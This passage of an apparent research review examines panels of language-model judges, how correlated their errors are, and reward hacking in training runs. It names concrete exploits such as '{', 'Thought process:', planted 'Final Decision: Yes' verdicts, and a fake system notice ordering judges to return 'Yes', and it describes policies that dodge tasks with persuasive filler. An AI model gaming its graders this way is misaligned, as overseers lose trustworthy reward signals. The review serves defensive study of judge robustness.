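A stricter rule could flag a pair only when at least two judges depart from the most common label. It would miss any errors on the 178 pairs with a single dissenter. The other eight judges were right on about 140 of these pairs and wrong on about 38, so the typical judge was wrong on roughly 50.

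| Rule | Pairs flagged | Share of the judge's errors caught | Share of flagged pairs that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 681 pairs at random | 681 | 68% | 32% |
| Flag if at least one judge dissents | 681 | 91% | 43% |
| Flag if at least two judges dissent | 503 | about 75% | about 49% |

Checking for dissent is more useful here for clearing items than for identifying errors. The judge's error rate falls from 32% to 9% when there is no dissent, but the judge is still more likely to be right than wrong when there is. Even the 9% error rate among cleared items is high for a safeguard, given that Kohli puts the rate for independent judges at about 0.02%.

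To keep false alarms down, the judges need to be accurate as well as independent. Nine independent judges who were each right 67.5% of the time would all be right on only about 29 pairs in 1,000, so the alarm would go off on about 97% of pairs. Most real judging tasks are probably easier than this one, so the alarm should go off less often on them.

The number of possible verdicts also affects whether judges disagree when all of them are wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels, which sets off the alarm. Judges that can only accept or reject can be wrong in only one way, so if all of them are wrong, they agree and the alarm doesn't go off.

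In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Yet for all but five questions (98.4%), at least one model chose the right answer.

Both figures describe the same answers, but they matter for different uses of a panel. The 87% counts against voting, since the majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. The 98.4% seems to support using a panel as an alarm, because for nearly every mistake, at least one other model had the right answer. Some other model was right on at least 24 of Gemini's 29 mistakes.

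However, some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions. A question with any disagreement therefore had only a 12% to 14% chance of being one that Gemini had got wrong, barely above the 9.5% for a question picked at random. The two weakest models were right less than 60% of the time, so an alarm that includes them goes off on most questions. Adding weak judges makes it more likely that at least one judge objects to a bad answer, but it also makes an objection weaker evidence that the answer is bad.

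The 87% figure also needs to be compared with a chance rate, since exam writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides a chance rate for a much smaller set of 46 graduate-level science questions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The chance rate accounted for each model's tendency to favor certain answer letters.

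| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The result is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. It supports the view that models from different companies share particular mistakes, but with so few questions it gives only a rough idea of how often they do. Ding also found that asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for a panel. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 attempts at a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

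The legal and science tests measured how models answer questions, not how they grade someone else's answers. A model that would choose a tempting wrong option seems likely to accept it when a policy gives it as an answer, but neither study tested this.

### When every judge is wrong

The effective number of independent judges poorly predicts how often all the judges fail together. If Kohli's panel behaved like 2.18 independent judges with a 32.5% error rate, all of them would be wrong on about 86 pairs in 1,000, but the actual number was 51.

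Chen's proof that pairwise correlations cannot determine the rate of joint failure explains why no adjustment to the formula would fix this. Chen also gives a simple model of how joint failures arise. Suppose that on a fraction π of questions every judge fails, perhaps because all of them learned the same misconception. On the remaining questions, each judge fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m judges fail is then

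π + (1 − π)aᵐ

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but π stays the same. If nine judges have π = 5% and a = 29%, each is wrong about 32.5% of the time, and all nine are wrong together on about 50 questions in 1,000. Their error correlation is only 0.11, so their effective number is 4.8. By that measure, this hypothetical panel has more than twice as much independent information as Kohli's, but all its judges are wrong together about as often.

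The effective number can improve while a panel gets worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an experiment that reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of 2,000 comparisons. The reversals were made where judges biased towards one position, such as the response shown first, already backed the answer that would now count as wrong. With 20% of the labels reversed, the effective number calculated from the votes had risen from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the verdicts backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right.

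On competition math, pairwise correlations accurately predicted how often two of Chen's models failed together, but increasingly underestimated the joint failure rate as the group grew. Extrapolating from pairs of judges to a large panel could therefore underestimate how often the whole panel fails together. On five of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed.

The format of the task affected how often all the models failed together. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, no question was missed by all 52 models. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers. Of 79 questions in this form, all the models failed 10.

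Luck probably explains part of the difference. When dozens of models choose among four options, one of them will often guess the right answer. A judge that accepts or rejects has only two options, so a lone correct dissent may just be a lucky guess. A developer who counts such dissents as evidence of independent judgment will overrate the panel.

Directly counting joint failures avoids these problems but requires many checked answers. Even after finding no joint failures in 130 questions, Chen could not rule out a true rate of nearly 3%.

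### Ambiguous questions and wrong labels

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. A wrong answer key, like any noisy outside check, makes judges look less independent than they are, and so does a key that allows only one of two reasonable answers.

The concern here is with questions that have no clear right answer or the wrong one in the answer key, not with hard questions. If a question is too hard for every judge, a bad answer can get past all of them, and the alarm does not go off, whatever the reason for their shared mistake. Shared difficulty is a cause of shared errors, so adjusting the statistics for it does not make an alarm safer.

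There is good evidence that ambiguous or faulty questions inflate the figures for shared mistakes. Of the 51 sentence pairs on which all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half had chosen the label that counted as correct. Of the five legal questions that every model missed, Manrique and colleagues describe one as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine. A third depended on a document the models had not received. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for a few of the science questions.

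Kohli tested whether this could explain the whole result. He divided the pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each third. Shuffling keeps each judge's error rate and a rough measure of difficulty, but removes any further tendency for judges to fail on the same pairs. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the original figure. The effective number was only 2.67 on the 179 pairs for which at least 80% of people agreed on the label.

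This rules out ambiguity as the whole explanation, but how much it explains remains unclear. Dividing the pairs into only three difficulty levels groups together pairs that differ widely in difficulty. When Kohli used ten levels, the share of the panel's lost accuracy that difficulty could explain rose from 6.8% to 13.5%, and on one of the other collections it reached about a third. The levels also reflect what people disagree about, which may differ from what language models find hard.

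To compare the judges with people, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the 100 human labels for each item. The draws are independent, so any correlation between the simulated people's errors must come from the items. The simulated panels had effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three collections, which correspond under the formula to correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.17. The judges' correlations were 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. On this crude comparison, the items could account for a fifth of the judges' correlation on the first collection and half on the third.

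Two checks in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* point to a smaller effect. Randomly reversing between 1% and 10% of the labels moved the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, because people tend to make them on confusing questions. The second check adjusted the frontier judges' correlation for how hard the open-weight judges had found each item, a measure of difficulty for models rather than people. The correlation hardly changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But small models may not find the same items hard as large models do.

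Instead of using a single correct label, Li and colleagues compared each judge's verdict with the full spread of human labels, so that a judge choosing a popular minority answer counted as less wrong than one choosing an answer that hardly anyone gave. This raised the panel's effective size by 50% to 65% on a separate measure of how varied the judges' errors were, which shows that using a single correct label makes judges look more alike than they are.

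Even so, Li and colleagues calculated that the full panel of 32 judges estimated the spread of human opinion only as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task.

The correct answer is least disputable for the 334 sentence pairs on which people agreed most. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same five of those pairs, or 1.5%. That is far below the 5.1% for the full sample, but nine judges that erred independently would almost never all be wrong on such a pair.

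## Exploits that fool one judge and not the others

Several teams have recorded training runs in which a policy exploited flaws in its training judge that held-out judges mostly did not share. The training judge's score rose, but the held-out judges' scores did not rise as much.

### Training runs in which the scores part

In the clearest case, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on math problems with known answers. A simple program accepted answers that matched the correct one. R1-Distill-Verifier, a small model the researchers had fine-tuned as a judge, then reviewed the rejected answers to find those that were right but oddly formatted.

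GPT-4o, a held-out judge, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The reward and GPT-4o's score moved together for about 450 training steps. Then the reward surged, and by the end of the run GPT-4o's score had fallen steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which R1-Distill-Verifier accepted as equivalent to the correct answer.

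The gap between the reward and GPT-4o's score is good evidence of exploitation here because GPT-4o had the correct answers and agreed almost perfectly with human graders (a kappa of 0.93 on 1,000 answers). The gap also stayed below 0.004 throughout a run with a different training judge, xVerify-3B, in which nothing was wrong.

Results are less clear-cut for open-ended questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as held-out judges. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three held-out judges rejected.

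With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed the difference. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 on that benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

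At the first measurement, the held-out judges already unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new medical credits. An alarm based only on the level of disagreement would have gone off immediately. The bad run differed from the good one partly because its level of disagreement kept rising.

GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion, reading in claims that the answer never made, and accepting an answer that was only on the right general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as many. So disagreement can appear even when the held-out judges share a flaw, if they have much less of it.

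### Seven judges and 14 kinds of degenerate answer

Whether a second judge would have caught the "{" depends on how many judges share that flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this for seven judges with half a billion to 35 billion parameters. For each of 471 math problems, they showed every judge the correct answer and, in place of a policy's answer, a string that solves nothing. They used 14 kinds of string, which fall into four groups. Huang and colleagues had used 13 of these kinds in their own tests.

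| What the string does | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 3 | "{"; random characters; "Thought process:" |
| Claims to be right | 4 | "True"; "C'est correct"; an appeal to unnamed theorems |
| Plants a grader's verdict in the answer | 5 | "Final Decision: Yes", repeated five times or spelled in look-alike letters |
| Gives the judge an instruction | 2 | A fake system notice that every check must return "Yes" |

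The judges differed widely. For each of two of the strings, the table gives the share of problems on which each judge accepted it as a correct answer. The last row shows an extra model that the researchers audited the same way but did not include among the seven.

| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
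| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.4% at most | 0.4% at most |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

The first two judges are close relatives, since Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning the second. The fine-tuned judge was the better of the two on ordinary answers, with an accuracy of 97.9% against 93.3%, yet it accepted "{" nearly five times as often. (Fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference, because the two judges had different prompts and only R1-Distill-Verifier saw the question.)

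A judge's size doesn't predict its vulnerability either. The smallest judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of the problems, while the largest accepted "{" on most of them but almost none of the other strings. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it resists the strings because there is no chain of reasoning for them to influence.

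These flaws can be very narrow. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for one string differed by up to 67 percentage points from its average for other strings of the same kind. Testing a judge with one meaningless symbol therefore tells a developer little about how it will treat others.

The study's acceptance rates imply that a disagreement alarm would detect these patterns if the panel included a resistant judge, though the study did not test such an alarm. Suppose a policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier as its judge has started answering "{", and xVerify is the held-out judge. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts this answer on 63% of problems and xVerify on at most 0.4%, so the two judges would disagree on at least 99% of the exploits that earn a reward.

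With Qwen3.6-35B as the held-out judge instead, the alarm would miss most of the rewarded "{" answers. Qwen3.6-35B accepts "{" on 84.7% of problems, so both judges must accept it on at least 47.7% of problems, which is about three-quarters of the cases that earn a reward. With the same held-out judge, the alarm would catch at least 95% of the rewarded "Thought process:" answers, so how well a panel works depends on the exploit.

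False alarms should be rare in this setting. On 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them wrong, R1-Distill-Verifier made about 21 mistakes and xVerify about 15, so the two would disagree on about 36 at most. That is far fewer than in Kohli's panel, because these judges have the easier task of comparing each answer with the correct one.

Some AI judges often accept the phrase "Thought process:" as a correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes finding this exploit when a training run collapsed and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase. On one set of reasoning questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the phrase 73% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 only 0.5%. A majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Claude could easily have passed it, but an alarm triggered by a single dissent would have caught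 Claude's rejection.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have glaring flaws that a policy trained against it doesn't exploit. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the policy did not exploit the judge, even though the judge accepted many degenerate answers when they tested it directly. They guessed that their policy was too weak to find the flaws.

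Lyu and colleagues offer a more exact explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it when it does. They call the product of the two rates, multiplied by the number of answers in a training step, the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × rate at which the policy produces the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

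A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy exploited "{" before "Thought process:", even though the judge accepted "{" less often (69% of the time, compared with 86%). The policy initially produced "{" 2.58% of the time and "Thought process:" only 0.56% of the time, so their exposures were about 4.6 and 1.2.

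The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced degenerate strings by itself (19 of 174,760 sampled answers), so to test this, the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by such strings. Each of the 14 patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The shares rotated between runs so that a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another while the judge's acceptance of it stayed the same.

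They then trained the policy against the seven judges in 36 runs, including three controls without planted strings. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

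In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one of them while either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. Exposure was right in all six. It also predicted the next exploit in three of four runs where a rule blocked one pattern, as a patch to the judge might.

Exposure also explains why policies exploited the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier more often than its parent. On hard problems, they exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the parent in one, which was the only run where a pattern's exposure to the parent was high enough. No policy exploited xVerify.

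All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On an easy problem most of the eight are correct, so an accepted "{" scores only slightly above the average. On a hard problem it may be the only answer to earn a reward, and GRPO reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly.

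A developer choosing a panel can use exposure to see which flaws the held-out judges most need to be free of. Before training starts, the developer can sample the policy, test the training judge, list the patterns with the highest exposure, and look for a second judge that rejects them. One list isn't enough for a whole run, because exposure at the start predicts the first exploit but is little help in predicting the second. In the run described above, "Thought process:" had displaced "{" by the end, because the judge accepted it more often and the policy had not stopped producing it.

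The method also covers only patterns that someone has thought to look for. The evidence comes from one small policy, math problems with whole-number answers, and strings the researchers planted, so it is still unclear whether exposure predicts what a larger policy finds without help.

### Whether an exploit carries over to another judge

The judges in these math experiments could compare each answer with the correct one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied judges that graded worked solutions to grade-school math problems without a reference answer. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families.

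Such judges accept many wrong answers before any training begins, so Wang measured the increase. If a judge's false-positive rate was F₀ at the start and is F now, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

A judge that accepted 40% of wrong answers at the start and accepts 70% now has a fooled fraction of 0.5. A value of 1 means it accepts every wrong answer, and a negative value means it accepts fewer than it did at first.

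Wang took wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge during training and had Llama-3.2-3B grade them. Answers learned against the weakest Qwen judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave a fooled fraction on Llama of 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one. Answers learned against the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges gave values from 0.07 to 0.36. (The figures for the 7-billion judge are somewhat unreliable, because they include some correct answers that the scoring program misread as wrong.)

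Llama may have accepted many of these answers even where the fooled fraction is near zero. Before training, it accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's. If the same baselines apply, the formula implies that it still accepted a little under half of the answers learned against the weakest judge and roughly 50% to 70% of those learned against the stronger ones. Used to check single answers, Llama would therefore have rejected only about half of even the most judge-specific exploits.

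Comparing the judges over a whole training run is much more informative. Late in training, the weakest Qwen judge accepted 98% to 99% of its policies' wrong answers. Llama accepted the answers that had fooled that judge about as often as it accepts wrong answers in general, so a developer tracking both acceptance rates would have seen the Qwen judge's climb towards 100% while Llama's hardly moved.

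Wang's reading of the answers that fooled each judge gives only limited support to the idea that a weak judge has odd flaws of its own, whereas an answer has to be broadly convincing to fool a strong one. If weak judges were simply missing bad arithmetic, arithmetic errors should be more common in the answers that fooled them, but they were the first error in 10 of 40 answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 12 of 40 for the 3-billion judge and 9 of 40 for the 7-billion judge.

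Judges of similar size also differ in how badly they can be fooled. After 100 steps of training against each judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.37 with Qwen's 7-billion judge, 0.67 with Llama's 8-billion judge and 0.85 with OLMo-2's 7-billion judge. The experiments were small. They used one set of problems, no judge above 8 billion parameters and two to four runs for each pairing. The transfer figures come from a single receiving judge, and Wang gives no margin of error for them.

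### Searching for disagreement on purpose

If disagreement reveals a judge's private flaws, a developer can go looking for it before any policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. With R₁ as the score from the target, R₂ as the score from the second model, and both on a common scale, the attacker tries to

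maximise R₁ − λR₂, while keeping R₁ above T

T is the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, so an attack succeeds only if the target scores it above T.

The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counted for far more than a high score from the target. Suppose the target and the second model give response A scores of 4 and 1, and response B scores of 1 and −2. The gap is 3 for both responses, but A is probably good, since both models rate it above average. With λ at 10, A earns the attacker −6 and B earns 21. When the researchers weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

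The researchers kept only responses whose R₁ − λR₂ was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If these values are roughly normally distributed, about one ordinary response in 40 would pass by chance. A high threshold matters because disagreement on ordinary responses tells us very little about their quality. In a test with two reward models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's responses.

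The researchers used outside checks to confirm that the target was the model in error. In a laboratory version, a larger reward model defined true quality, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. For three leading reward models, four people compared each attack with an ordinary response without knowing which method had produced each response, and two large language models made the same comparison. The table shows how often the attack was rated worse in each check, although the target had scored it higher.

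| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The one large discrepancy is Llama 405B's verdict on the attacks against Llama-Nemotron 70B. Bukharin and colleagues point out that such responses may fool LLM judges too. Llama-Nemotron is built on a Llama model, so it may share a weakness with Llama 405B, though the study did not test this.

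Each target model had a different flaw. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks developed against Skywork-Gemma worked only weakly on the other models, and attacks developed against one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

The researchers then used the attacks to repair reward models. They paired about 1,000 attack responses with better ordinary responses, labeled the ordinary ones as preferred, added the pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Their peak quality was only slightly higher in the laboratory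 version, so the main gain was delaying exploitation. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

There is reason to doubt that the repair extends much beyond the flaws the attacker found. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were so alike. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that the study did not test the repaired models against standard attacks. In their own experiments, training a model to resist one kind of attack often left it vulnerable to others, and combining several kinds worked better. New flaws also keep turning up. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a reward model at the top of a leading benchmark gave random gibberish low scores but scored optimised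 gibberish above GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time.

### What these exploits have in common

Most of the exploits that one judge accepts and another rejects are crude. A person would see at a glance that "{" is not an answer and that a response without punctuation is badly written. Each exploit also depends on a narrow flaw, sometimes triggered by only a single string, that at least one available judge doesn't have. Wang's exploits aren't crude. They are fluent solutions with a wrong step, and a second judge caught them less reliably than the others.

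It is harder to say how common such exploits are among all the exploits a policy might find, because researchers searched in ways that favored this kind. Lyu and colleagues included xVerify because it was almost never fooled in earlier tests. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker earns a reward only when the second model gives a low score, so it cannot find a response that both models overrate.

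## Exploits that fool every judge

Some judges have a narrow flaw that makes them accept "{" as a correct answer, but a judge without that flaw will reject it. A fluent solution with one wrong step is harder to catch because several judges may accept it just because it looks right. Training a policy against a single judge can make the policy better at producing such solutions, and using the whole panel as the reward can make the policy even better at producing them.

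### Training against one judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems, then graded them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected and trained it on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The main runs had two rounds of this.

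Zhou also turned off the model's reasoning mode and asked for a short structured reply. This held its accuracy to about 20%, which left plenty of wrong answers for training to make more convincing. A program compared every final answer with an answer key withheld from both the policy and the judge.

When Zhou used the judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead and changed nothing else. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, so the rise came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward.

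Wang saw much the same with judges that were separate from the policy. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, but the share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% as the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

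Zhou then gave the trained policy's answers to judges not used in the training. The last column of the table applies Wang's fooled fraction to Zhou's figures, where 0 means no change and 1 means the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
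| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.20 |

Every judge became easier to fool, but by very different amounts. Gemma comes from a different developer than the training judge, yet the new errors fooled it almost as thoroughly. They fooled Llama much less. Wang's transfer test used only one judge, a smaller Llama model, and its results on answers learned against the stronger Qwen judges were similar to Llama's 0.17 here. The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest.

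The table comes from the mildest of Zhou's three runs. Across all three runs, the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges unanimously accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Llama alone must have accepted at least that many, which would put its fooled fraction at about a third.

The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy, with bad arithmetic, rather than strings like "{", and they were shorter than those that had passed before. After training, all three families accepted 255 wrong answers that they hadn't all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. Starting with a stricter judge didn't help. Qwen3-8B at first accepted only 44% of its own wrong answers, against 65% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but after training on its own verdicts it accepted 93%.

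### The shared-plausibility argument

Training against a Qwen model can also teach a policy to fool Gemma. Zhou argues that this happens because a judge with no correct answer to compare with can only react to how plausible an answer looks, and different judges rely on much the same signs of plausibility.

To make this precise, let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. Zhou makes two assumptions. Greater plausibility never lowers any judge's chance of accepting, and among equally plausible answers the judges' verdicts are independent. A standard inequality then gives, for three judges,

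average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

The left side is the share of wrong answers that all three judges accept. The right side is what that share would be if the judges erred independently.

Suppose all of a policy's correct answers and half of its wrong answers look plausible. Each of three judges accepts a plausible answer 90% of the time and an implausible one 10% of the time. Training then teaches the policy to make all its wrong answers look plausible too.

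| | Wrong answers, before training | Wrong answers, after training | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given judge accepts | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| All three accept | 36.5% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| At least one rejects | 63.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| The judges split | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Twice as many wrong answers now fool every judge, but the judges disagree exactly as often as before, so a developer who monitors only the disagreement rate would miss the increase.

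Zhou also proves that a voting rule can't fix this if it accepts any answer that all the judges accept and never counts a judge's switch from rejecting to accepting against an answer. Majority vote and unanimity both meet these conditions. When every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, any such rule is almost certain to accept it too.

On wrong answers from before training, the three families were unanimous in accepting 44%, compared with the 24% expected from multiplying their separate acceptance rates. After training, they unanimously accepted 55%, compared with an expected 47%. The excess over independence therefore shrank as the panel got worse, which fits the argument. The same thing happens in the example, where the judges' errors are strongly correlated before training and independent after it. Low correlation on a trained policy's answers is easy to misread, because it may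 just mean that the judges accept nearly everything.

The assumptions are still too simple. The loopholes in the last section contradict the first assumption, since a string that one judge accepted as a correct answer didn't fool another. Llama's results don't fit the assumptions well either. Its acceptance of right answers fell from 75% to 65% during training, while Gemma's stayed at 97%, so Llama must respond to something that Gemma ignores. The proof about voting rules also doesn't apply as long as even one judge keeps rejecting the errors, and Llama still rejected 43% of them. The usefulness of those rejections depends on how often Llama also rejects right answers.

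### What a dissent is worth

A judge's rejection is evidence of a bad answer only if the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Dividing the rejection rate for wrong answers by the rate for right ones shows how strong that evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the rejection carries no information. This calculation uses the rates published in Zhou's paper but does not appear there.

| Who rejects | Wrong / right answers rejected, before | Ratio | Wrong / right answers rejected, after | Ratio |
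|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% / 25.0% | 2.1 | 43.2% / 35.0% | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6% / 2.9% | 8.1 | 8.2% / 3.1% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1% / 5.4% | 8.0 | 23.4% / 6.9% | 3.4 |
| At least one of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 56.2% / 25.1% | 2.2 | 44.8% / 36.2% | 1.2 |

Llama rejected almost as many answers after training (42%) as before (46%), but its rejections became less informative. A rejection raised the chance that an answer was wrong from 79% to 89% before training, but only from 80% to 83% after. For a policy that was wrong 20% of the time, the same likelihood ratios would have raised the chance of error to 34% before training and 24% after.

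These rates include all of Llama's rejections, even those where the training judge also rejected the answer. After training, the training judge rejected so few answers that it accepted at least three-quarters of the ones Llama rejected.

Gemma and Qwen3-14B lost less of their usefulness, though they rejected few of the wrong answers. Gemma's ratios are also imprecise, because it rejected only about eight right answers each time. Flagging an answer when any of the three model families rejects it is no more useful than relying on Llama alone, because most of the rejections come from Llama.

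### When the gap between judges never opens

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which comparing judges would have been falsely reassuring. The researchers adapted Gao and colleagues' design to open-ended requests, using gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

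Policies trained against judges that gave a score straight away showed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's score rose towards 9 while the gold judge's score eventually fell. When policies were trained against the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of these policies, which they had built on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy consistently avoided the task, giving excuses for not answering along with text designed to sway a grader. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about this, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

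These exploits also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

The three judges that accepted these outputs were less independent than they look. OpenAI built both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the Qwen judge had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b. That link seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, exploits learned against it no longer carried over to the gold judge, and the gold score fell as the training score rose. A developer would hardly have noticed the difference on ordinary responses,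 where this judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well as the other Qwen judge did (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

The policy's starting point mattered as well. Policies that began as Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

### A rubric that misleads the whole panel

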